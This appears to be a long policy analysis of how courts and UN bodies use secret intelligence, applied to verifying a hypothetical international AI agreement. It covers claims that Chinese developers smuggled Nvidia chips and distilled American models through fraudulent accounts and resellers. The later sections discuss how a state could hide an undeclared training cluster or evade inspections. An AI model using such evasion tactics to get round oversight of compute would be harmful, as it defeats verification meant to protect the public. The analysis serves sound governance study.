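In 1993 the UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people for crimes committed in the wars there. Its prosecutors had no satellites or informants of their own, so they depended on governments that did. Rule 70 of the tribunal's procedure let a government give the prosecutor information in confidence as a lead. *Rule 70 material*, from the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, quotes the main provision, which barred the prosecutor from disclosing information used "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence" without the provider's consent.

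The accused therefore saw the evidence that prosecutors found by following a lead, but usually not the lead itself. If the prosecutor wanted to present the original information in court, the government had to agree and the accused had to see it first. Even then, the judges could not order the government to produce more documents or send an official to explain them, but they could exclude the evidence if it would make the trial unfair.

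The appeals judges interpreted this protection broadly. In 2002, during the case against former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević, they held that it covered what a person with important knowledge had told the prosecutor, as well as his name and subject, according to ICTY's *Public Version of the Confidential Decision on the Interpretation and Application*. When Wesley Clark, the American general who had commanded NATO's Kosovo campaign, testified the following year, American officials were in the courtroom and could ask for deletions from the transcript before the public saw it.

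Defendants found it harder to get intelligence that might help them. In 2006 the appeals judges set aside an order requiring the United States and NATO to produce intercepted communications that the defendant Dragoljub Ojdanić wanted. They held that a government or organisation need not produce intelligence that originated with someone else. Originator control limited what the tribunal could obtain as well as what it could disclose.

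### How confidentiality agreements stopped the Lubanga trial

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in 2002, adopted a similar rule in Article 54(3)(e) of its statute. The prosecutor may receive documents in confidence, solely to generate new evidence, and agree not to disclose them without the provider's consent. But Article 67(2) requires the prosecutor to give the accused any evidence that suggests innocence, reduces guilt or weakens the prosecution's case, and the judges decide if there is doubt. If a confidential document helps the accused and the provider refuses consent, the prosecutor cannot meet both obligations.

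This happened in the Court's first trial. Thomas Lubanga, the leader of a Congolese militia, was due to be tried in June 2008 on charges of using children under 15 as soldiers. The ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008) says the prosecutor was withholding 207 items from him. About 95 might have helped show his innocence or reduce his guilt, and another 112 were relevant to preparing his defence. The UN, which had peacekeepers in Congo, had supplied 156 of the items.

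The prosecutor could not show most of the items even to the judges, because his agreement with the UN barred him from sharing them with the rest of the Court. The judges promised to keep the documents secret, but the UN and at least one other provider still refused. Six providers, whom the judges could not identify, let them see redacted versions of 32 documents.

The prosecutor described the contents only by category. Some items suggested that Lubanga had acted under duress, had tried to demobilise child soldiers, or had too little control over the people who committed the crimes. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judges that nothing in the documents would affect the verdict and that he had given the defence similar material. The judges replied that Lubanga was entitled to the documents as well as the similar material, and that the prosecutor could not decide for them which evidence mattered.

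The agreements had become routine. The prosecution admitted in court that it had never meant to use the UN documents only as leads. It wanted to obtain them quickly, pick out the ones that would make good evidence, and then ask for permission to use them. The judges called this "a wholesale and serious abuse" of Article 54(3)(e), though they accepted that the UN had acted in good faith. They halted the trial on 13 June, ten days before it was due to start.

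The prosecutor asked them to resume it in July, and they refused in September. According to International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga Case*, the judges wanted to read every document without deletions. By mid-October the providers had agreed to give them full access. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008), issued on 21 October, upheld the decision to halt the trial and set out what should happen in similar cases:

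1. The trial judges receive the confidential documents.
2. In a hearing with only the prosecutor present, they decide whether the defence would normally have a right to see them.
3. If so, the prosecutor tells the provider about the ruling and asks for consent.
4. If the provider refuses, the judges cannot order disclosure. They look for measures that would keep the trial fair without it.

The prosecutor had suggested such measures, including providing summaries or similar documents from another source, formally accepting a fact in the accused's favour, and withdrawing a charge. The appeals judges thought these might work in some circumstances, particularly when there were only a few documents. If no measure can make the trial fair, the judges have to stop it.

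The trial judges lifted the halt in November, after reading the documents. JURIST's *ICC to resume Lubanga trial after agreement to release evidence* (2008) reports that the judges were no longer concerned that the information could help Lubanga's defence. The trial opened in January 2009, and the Court convicted him in 2012. The prosecutor may have been right about the documents, but the judges could not know this until they read them.

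A verification body could make the same mistake by promising State A never to share its reports outside the Secretariat. State A might also have a report suggesting that the chips at the smelter only run a finished model, which might be legal. Neither the IAEA's statute nor Rule 70 obliged a government to volunteer such a report. An AI agreement could require each supplier of intelligence to say whether it had any contrary evidence, although only the supplier would know if it had answered honestly.

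Stopping the case would be a poor remedy against State B. Lubanga stayed in custody while the lawyers argued, but a training run would continue. The body would do better to treat the intelligence only as a lead.

### The Kadi judgments

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the UN Security Council's list of people associated with Osama bin Laden in October 2001. UN member states had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. At first nobody told him why he had been listed, and in 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the EU measure against him for that reason. The court left the measure in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

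The Security Council's sanctions committee then allowed the EU to send Kadi a summary of its reasons for listing him. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that the main reason was that he had founded and run a charity, the Muwafaq Foundation. The European Commission asked for his comments and listed him again. He sued, and in 2010 the General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled in his favour. The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010) reports that the court demanded a full and rigorous review and found the summary insufficient.

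The Commission, the member states' Council and Britain appealed, and they lost in July 2013. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that authorities may sometimes have to keep evidence from the accused, but held that they cannot rely on evidence they keep from the judges. The judges can ask for secret material and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, they consider whether a summary would help the accused to respond, and whether his inability to see the evidence should reduce its weight. The accused does not have to prove his innocence, but one serious reason with enough support can justify a listing, even if the authorities do not prove their other allegations.

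The Court thought most of the reasons given to Kadi were specific enough for him to answer. The claim that he owned firms in Albania that had funnelled money to extremists was too vague, because it identified neither the firms nor the dates. The other reasons failed for lack of evidence. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Commission had nothing to produce beyond the UN's summary. The governments that had asked the EU to freeze Kadi's assets had not given it the evidence it would need to defend the decision.

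The judgment did not establish that Kadi was innocent. In March 2012 an American judge had upheld separate US sanctions against him under a test more favourable to the government. Both rulings could have been correct, because the US government was defending its own decision with its own records, while the Commission was defending another body's decision with a summary.

The General Court adopted rules for secret evidence in 2015, and they became usable at the end of 2016, once it had arrangements for storing such material. A government or EU institution may show the judges information without first giving it to the other side. The judges decide whether it is relevant and whether disclosure would harm security or international relations. If they see no such harm, the supplier can still refuse disclosure, but the judges then ignore the information. If they do see harm, they may order a summary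 of the information's essential content. They may rely on evidence the other side has not seen only where it is essential and strictly necessary, and they must take into account that the other side could not respond to it. Governments appear to have made little use of the procedure in its first years, perhaps because they would rather lose a sanctions case than show their intelligence to judges from other countries.

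### The Ombudsperson who reads the file

In 2009, under pressure from cases such as Kadi's, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review the cases of people who ask to be removed from what is now the ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida sanctions list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses the allegations with the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the name on the list. The Council never gave a court authority over the list. Kadi used the Ombudsperson procedure, and the UN removed him in October 2012, nine months before he won in the EU's highest court.

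The Ombudsperson may read classified material that the petitioner will never see. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson argues that the petitioner benefits from an independent person examining this material, even if nobody else sees it. The petitioner learns the allegations in general terms and can respond to them. Governments can request the Ombudsperson's full report, but they receive it only if the sanctions committee approves and after confidential passages are removed. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) reported seven such requests in one period and said the committee had approved six.

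No rule obliges governments to share classified information with the Ombudsperson, so the Office has to negotiate access with each one. Its published list contains 21 states. Austria and Romania have formal agreements, and the other 19 have less formal arrangements, the latest of which was made with Iraq in June 2022. Syria agreed in 2016 to share information case by case. The United States, which probably has more relevant intelligence than any other country on the list, joined only in November 2015. The list also includes Britain and France, but not Russia or China.

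If a government refuses access, the Ombudsperson must decide whether the available information provides a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A government that withholds its best evidence may therefore fail to meet this test. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. A government with a veto can still keep the name listed by using it in the Council, but it must do so openly and against the advice of the Ombudsperson, who has studied the case.

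The arrangement depends heavily on one person's judgment. A petitioner cannot tell whether the Ombudsperson read the original reports or a version prepared for the review, or whether the government withheld anything. Most of the early petitions led to removal from the sanctions list, which suggests that the Ombudsperson was not just approving what governments wanted, although people with strong cases were also more likely to apply.

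### What the MH17 judges did without the American images

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Within days John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said American imagery had captured the launch. The United States did not publish the images or give them to the Dutch-led criminal investigation.

In the MH17 case, the United States gave investigators a memorandum stating where the missile had come from, and shared the classified basis for it with Dutch military intelligence. A Dutch counterterrorism prosecutor with a security clearance read the classified material and reported that it supported the memorandum. The defence could read the memorandum but not the classified material. *Anatomy of US/Dutch Duplicity on MH17*, a commentary hostile to the prosecution, claims that the Dutch had received only a classified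 report about the images. If so, the prosecutor could confirm that the memorandum matched the report, but could not check whether the report described the images accurately.

The judges asked Washington to release the images or let someone view them under special conditions, and Washington refused. Russia complained about the refusal after the verdict (Sputnik, 2022), and that complaint was fair. Russia also objected to anonymous testimony and said Ukraine had withheld radar data.

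On 17 November 2022 the court convicted three men, in their absence, of destroying the aircraft and murdering everyone on board. It had no doubt that a Buk missile had come from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) lists evidence for this, including photographs of the smoke trail, intercepted calls, phone mast data, pictures of the launcher being moved, and a protected witness. It also lists satellite images, which must have come from another source because the court never received the American ones. The judges could therefore identify the launch site without accepting the American memorandum or the Dutch prosecutor's account of it.

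One anonymous witness, M58, said he had been near the launch. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech of the Public Prosecution Service day 2 (21 December 2021)* (2021) says that he was examined for four days in late 2020. Dutch law allows an examining magistrate to establish such a witness's identity and put the defence's questions to him without revealing who he is. This is a better safeguard than a summary because the defence can test the witness's account for contradictions. State A's engineer could testify in the same way if State A first got him out of the country.

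The court acquitted the fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov, the only one who had sent lawyers, of involvement in the attack. The acquittal concerned his own role and was unrelated to the withheld images, but it suggests that the judges did not accept everything the prosecution argued. The prosecution did not appeal.

### The aviation council's decision against Russia

The criminal court tried individuals and could not make a finding against Russia. In 2015 Russia had vetoed a Security Council proposal for an international tribunal for the attack. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took the case to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that oversees the main treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's Council of 36 governments can decide disputes about the treaty.

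Russia contested the case at first but withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024. In May 2025, the Council decided that the claims were well founded in fact and law. It found that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the treaty, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In September 2025, Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, as the treaty allows.

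The ICAO Council resembles the IAEA Board in that its members represent governments and may vote for political reasons. But a state cannot vote on a dispute to which it is a party, and no member has a veto. The losing side can also ask judges to review the decision. A great power with a Security Council veto could not block this finding, because it had accepted the procedure in an ordinary treaty long before the dispute.

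The applicants also had unusually strong open evidence. The investigation had lasted eight years, and a court had already examined witnesses, wreckage and recorded calls. A hidden training run would leave much less open evidence, and a council that learned of it within weeks would have no earlier judgment to rely on.

### Whether an accused can answer a summary

The main objection to these procedures is that people cannot rebut evidence they have not seen. Kadi's case only partly answers it. He had seen only a summary, but he won because the judges required the authorities to support the allegations he denied. If the Commission had shown the judges a secret report, Kadi could not have pointed out that its author had a grudge against him or had confused him with somebody else, and a judge reading the report alone might never have thought to ask about either possibility.

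A summary is more useful to the accused when it contains details they can check. Kadi could not rebut the allegation about unnamed Albanian firms because he could not check the accounts of a firm he couldn't identify. State B could answer a claim that training began in March at a particular smelter by opening the building. It would have far more trouble with a claim that "senior managers" knew the site should have been declared, because it would need to know which managers, and naming them could expose the informant.

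Some countries try to reduce this disadvantage with special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearances. They see the secret evidence and challenge it for the accused, but usually cannot discuss it with him after seeing it. In *A. and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could make a detention hearing fair only if the accused knew the allegations in enough detail to give the advocate useful instructions. A detention hearing was unfair if the accused was shown only general assertions and the decision relied mainly on secret evidence.

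A state can usually answer a specific allegation better than an individual can, because it controls the site and the records and can question the staff, as Iran could despite its limited access to the documents against it. The objection still has force when the site is empty, the records are digital, and the finding depends mostly on a source that only the accuser has questioned. No court or council in these cases openly made a finding against someone on that basis, so the outcomes cannot show that doing so would be fair.

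### Which procedures could bind a state

ICAO's is the only one of these procedures that has produced a finding against a state. An AI agreement could copy its main features fairly directly, including written arguments from both sides, no vote for the parties to the dispute, and an appeal to judges. The United States and China would have to accept these features before knowing which of them would be accused first. Both are generally reluctant to let outside judges rule on their security, so the appeal would probably be the hardest part to negotiate.

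The rule on confidential leads could apply to a state almost unchanged, because it governs what investigators may do with information, whoever is accused. The Lubanga procedure would need more adaptation. Someone outside the Secretariat would have to check the confidential material for evidence that helped the accused state.

The Kadi judgments are about measures that the EU itself imposes. States can challenge such measures too, and in 2021 the Court of Justice allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions. But the court can only cancel these measures. It cannot declare that a foreign government has broken an arms control treaty, and such a declaration would not bind that government.

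The Ombudsperson hears only people, companies and groups on the sanctions list. A cleared reviewer could still work between states, but both sides would have to trust the reviewer. In the MH17 case, the Dutch prosecutor was checking an ally's intelligence, and his country had lost more citizens in the attack than any other, so Russia had little reason to accept his word. The United States and China could each approve a small panel in advance, though each would worry about showing its secrets to someone the other had approved.

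The ICJ dealt with a state's refusal to disclose secret evidence in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The court asked Britain for a naval order, but Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. Because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was, the court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. The court inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

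## American claims about how Chinese companies trained AI models

Since 2025, American officials and companies have made several accusations about how Chinese companies trained their AI models. No international agreement restricted that training, so no verification body had to decide whether the accusations were true. They still show how much an accuser is willing to publish about a foreign AI developer, and that outsiders can check little of it. Some rest on government information that officials did not describe, and others on AI companies' records of who had used their models.

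### What officials said about DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivalled the best American ones and had supposedly cost very little to train. Since 2022 the United States had barred Nvidia from selling its H100 chip to China. For about a year Nvidia could still sell China a weaker version, the H800.

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export rules. According to the Reuters report, which NDTV carried as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official would not say whether the attempt had worked or give details of the shell companies. The official also said DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, which the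 export rules generally allowed, so "access" to many H100s does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek had imported any.

Nvidia contradicted the official, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that another AI company's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia knows whom it sold chips to but may not know who ended up with them, and it had a commercial interest in denying that its products were being smuggled.

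In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, cited company records of Nvidia helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The records fit Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek used H800s, but they do not rule out that DeepSeek also used H100s without the knowledge of Nvidia's engineers.

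The State Department official also said that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services. The official did cite some evidence for this claim, saying that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related organisations. Reuters could not verify the records. A mention might mean only that an army unit wanted to run one of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. The official said the support went further and included services to military research institutes. Publishing a few of the contracts would have let outsiders judge whether that was true.

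### The claim about Blackwell chips

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a second, more specific accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States did not allow into China. The official said the chips were "likely" at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

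Reuters described the statement as US government confirmation, because The Information, a technology news site, had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips to train its next model. The statement would independently corroborate that story only if the official and the site's sources had learned of the chips separately. A source for the story may well have read the same government report as the official.

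The official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of Blackwells makes the claim harder to disprove. If experts found traces of the chips in the finished model, they would confirm the claim, but if they found none, the official could say that DeepSeek had removed them. Some American analysts reasoned similarly about the wall at Curveball's warehouse, thinking Iraq had put it up to deceive them.

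On 24 April, DeepSeek released a preview of a new model, V4, which it had adapted for chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. This is probably the model the official meant. The Huawei version neither supports nor contradicts the claim, because a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China.

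Anthropic made the most detailed accusation by a company on the same day as the Blackwell claim. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total.

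In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI had told the House China committee that month about evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo of 23 April in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models. Kratsios wrote that the government had information indicating this, but he did not name any companies or describe the information. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments, and sent a separate message to Beijing. The cable to diplomats mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and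 MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named two months earlier.

### What the companies' logs can establish

An AI company's logs record the requests that reach its servers, and can include each request's account, network address, time and text. The logs are first-hand evidence, and their existence is not secret. Anthropic could let an outside auditor read them without endangering an informant. It would have to protect its customers' privacy, and would want to keep distillers from learning how it detects them, but these problems are much smaller than those an intelligence agency faces when it shares evidence.

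Anthropic said it was publishing its post to make the evidence available. The post contains totals, descriptions of Anthropic's methods and one example prompt, which the company had reworded, but no logs, lists of accounts or network addresses. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the count, and the accused companies cannot check whether a particular account belonged to one of their employees.

The logs are better evidence that a group of accounts acted together than of who was behind them. The DeepSeek accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it used request metadata (the technical details attached to each request) to trace these accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. A close match would be fairly persuasive, but Anthropic does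 not say in its post what matched. The developers also bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated the two.

The logs also don't record what happened to the answers after they left Anthropic's servers. The evidence was strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the requests before MiniMax released its model and could compare their timing with the company's published plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with collecting training data, although ordinary customers might also switch quickly to a better model.

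Even if DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers, the number of exchanges does not show how much it gained. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 150,000 answers would total 300 million tokens, about 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek said it had first trained its V3 model. But developers use far less data in later stages of training, when they teach a model to reason or follow instructions, so 150,000 good examples could matter a lot then. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation was to any one company.

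Anthropic also had an interest in the matter, since the companies it accused were its competitors and it used the post to argue for export controls it had long supported. A verification body would have to treat its logs as evidence from an interested party, much as the IAEA should have treated forensic tests by the government that supplied the alleged studies.

### The advisory of September 2026

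The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint advisory. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and listed which American models each had targeted. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they said that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 models. They also described how the companies hid their requests, for example by using resellers that removed identifying details.

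The advisory carries an intelligence agency's name, but its contents may not have come from intelligence. Some of the details had appeared in Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and prompts asking a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic had said it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities. Where the agencies were repeating Anthropic's evidence, their advisory does not corroborate it. The accusations also covered models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Those companies' logs would be separate evidence if each company had identified the traffic itself.

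One detail cannot be right as the press reported it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and that the models it targeted included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models with similar names, or the press may have combined two separate lists. The error is probably innocent, but a verification body should ask an accuser to explain such an error before relying on the rest of its claims.

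The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld points out that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. The lack of such evidence would matter a great deal under an AI agreement, unless the agreement made China responsible for all training on its territory.

Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers use American models' answers came from the developers themselves. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages and using them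 to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to generate training material. These papers are easy to authenticate and came from people with no motive to incriminate themselves. They show that the practice was common and often open, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot ran a network of false accounts.

### How DeepSeek and Beijing replied

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about its chips in 2025 or 2026. It had earlier said that it trained V3 on data collected from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. Because of the word "intentionally", the denial does not rule out training on ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. It covers only V3 and OpenAI, so it does not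 address the later accusation about Claude. None of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The Chinese embassy in Washington answered the Blackwell claim by criticising American export controls in general, without saying whether DeepSeek had the chips. In April it responded more bluntly to the distillation allegations, calling them "groundless" and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and it took the same position in September.

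Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. If this account is accurate, the two sides disagreed at least partly about when distillation counts as theft, and not only about whether anyone had copied American models.

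AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported on 27 July that China had made an accusation of its own. Such a charge would be harder to support with logs, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. An American company could run one on its own computers and collect millions of answers, and the developer would have no record of it. The developer's licence might well allow this too.

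### What an outside body would need to test the Blackwell claim

The Blackwell claim is the closest of these accusations to the one State A might make about the smelter. It alleges that DeepSeek had Blackwells, that they were in Inner Mongolia, that it trained its new model on them, and that they had reached China in breach of American export rules. Compliance with an AI agreement would probably depend less on American export rules than on whether China had declared the cluster and what it trained there.

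Suppose Washington took the claim to a verification body. The following evidence would help to test it:

| Evidence | What it could show | Whether Washington could hand it over safely |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers | Which customer first bought the chips found at the site | Yes, if the numbers came from Nvidia's sales records. No, if an informant copied them from the racks. |
| Purchase records | Who ordered the chips, who paid and where the seller shipped them | Often, if they came from customs, company registers or a criminal case. Rarely, if an agency intercepted or stole them. |
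| Site imagery | The size of the building, its power supply and cooling, and when construction took place | Yes. It could give the coordinates and let the body buy commercial images. |
| Access to the cluster | The number and type of chips present on the day | Washington could not provide this. China would have to admit the inspectors. |
| Training records | Which chips trained which model, and when | Probably not. Any copies would most likely have come from an insider or a hacked computer. |

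The coordinates of DeepSeek's data centre would be the easiest to share, particularly if the site was already publicly known. But overhead images would prove very little, because a hall full of Blackwells looks much like a hall full of Huawei chips, and DeepSeek could lawfully own a large data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Serial numbers would be more useful, and Washington could hide which ones it already knew. If an informant had supplied the numbers of 200 chips, handing over only those would reveal to China that someone had been near the racks. Washington could instead ask Nvidia for the serial number of every Blackwell chip it had sold, and inspectors could compare the full list with the chips they found. Inspectors would need to read the numbers from the hardware themselves, because someone could remove a label or alter what a computer reports about its chips.

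Purchase records would still exist even if the chips were gone. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the supply of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Invoices from such a prosecution would have a known history, and a court might already have tested them. They could show that a shipment went to a company connected with DeepSeek, but not which model the chips trained.

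Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. Two months passed between the official's statement and the preview of V4, long enough to move a lot of equipment. If inspectors had visited in May and found only Huawei chips, the official's claim could still have been true. If they had found Blackwells, DeepSeek could have said the chips arrived after it trained V4.

Training records would come closest to settling how DeepSeek trained its model. DeepSeek would have the originals, such as schedules showing which machines worked on the model and copies of the model saved during training. If the United States had stolen copies of these records, it could use them without disclosing them by telling inspectors which weeks to ask about. But if DeepSeek then gave inspectors altered records, the United States might be the only party able to tell, and it could not prove the alteration without showing its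 own copies.

The official refused to explain how the government knew that DeepSeek intended to remove technical signs from a model it had not yet released, but the prediction itself may have revealed the kind of source. A satellite cannot show such an intention. If the prediction was more than a guess, it probably came from someone inside DeepSeek, an intercepted message or a hacked computer, and DeepSeek's security staff could have worked that out from the Reuters report.

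## What draft AI agreements say about national intelligence

Washington had no international body to which it could take the Blackwell claim. A few researchers have described agreements that would create one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote out a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades, because they fear such AI could cause human extinction. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and they present the text as an example for negotiators to change.

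The treaty would make State A's case about the smelter much simpler. It bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. States must keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. If inspectors found a few dozen undeclared H100s running together in the smelter, State B would be in breach whatever the chips were doing. The treaty also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so State A would not need an intercepted message to prove intent.

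### How intelligence would reach the technical body

A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day. Under Article X, its Information Consolidation division would receive findings from national agencies, declarations from states and reports from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect the body to rely mainly on governments. They think an international spying service good enough to reassure every state would be unprecedented. They also think it would be unnecessary, because rivals would watch each other anyway.

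Article X therefore does not oblige any state to spy. Article IV, however, requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report it, even if the party found it "through the Party's own verification efforts". The drafters probably had runs on the party's own territory in mind, since the party must also halt the run, but the clause is not restricted to those runs. Read literally, it would require State A to report the smelter even if it could not protect its source.

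Article X also repeats the old treaty clauses on national technical means, but the treaty's definition of those means includes "cyber" capabilities, with no reason given. State A could therefore accuse State B of interference for patching a security hole, and the treaty has no clause for deciding whether State A's hacking was lawful. Baker and colleagues mention that better security for AI models could also make cyber intelligence less useful for verification. Governments have good reasons to want that security, because anyone who steals a dangerous model can run it.

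The definition does not cover human sources, but the engineer at the smelter could qualify as a whistleblower. Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the coalition or to one of its members, so telling State A's intelligence service would count. State B could not prosecute him or punish his family, and other parties would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or IAEA safeguards protects an informant from his own government. This asks a lot of any government, since it comes close to legalising espionage on one subject. State B could evade the rule by charging him with a different offence.

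### How inspectors would get into the smelter

State A could begin with a complaint under Article XI. It would notify State B, the head of the technical body, and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. State B would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If State A found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection.

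State A could also skip the complaint and ask for an inspection under Article X, which requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The council could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. If its members agreed to an inspection, State B would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Until they arrived, officials from another party could watch the smelter and search anyone leaving it. Both State A and State B would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

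These deadlines are short for diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of the draft's complaint procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. But Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the banned threshold in 1.2 days, before State B even had to acknowledge the complaint. They deliberately set the threshold low, and real training is slower than that. A run 100 times as large would take the same chips nearly four months at best, so inspectors who arrived after a week or two could still prevent most of it. Searching vehicles would make it harder to remove the chips, but State B could still send the model's files out over a cable.

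The paper also suggests that inspectors might find the smelter without a spy by visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. It adds that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. Visiting every smelter would also conceal which one State A had a tip about. But China has far more than 20 aluminium smelters, so this would work only if the visits did not count towards the annual limit on challenge inspections.

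### The accused state's veto

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection would need consensus, and the treaty does not exclude an accused member from the decision. If State B is one of the two, it could block an inspection of the smelter by voting no.

The United States or China could probably also block a finding against itself, though a smaller country could not. Under Article XI the council may order remedies, such as giving up chips, if it "determines there was a violation". Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions. The treaty does not define that word, but a decision to penalise a member would very likely qualify.

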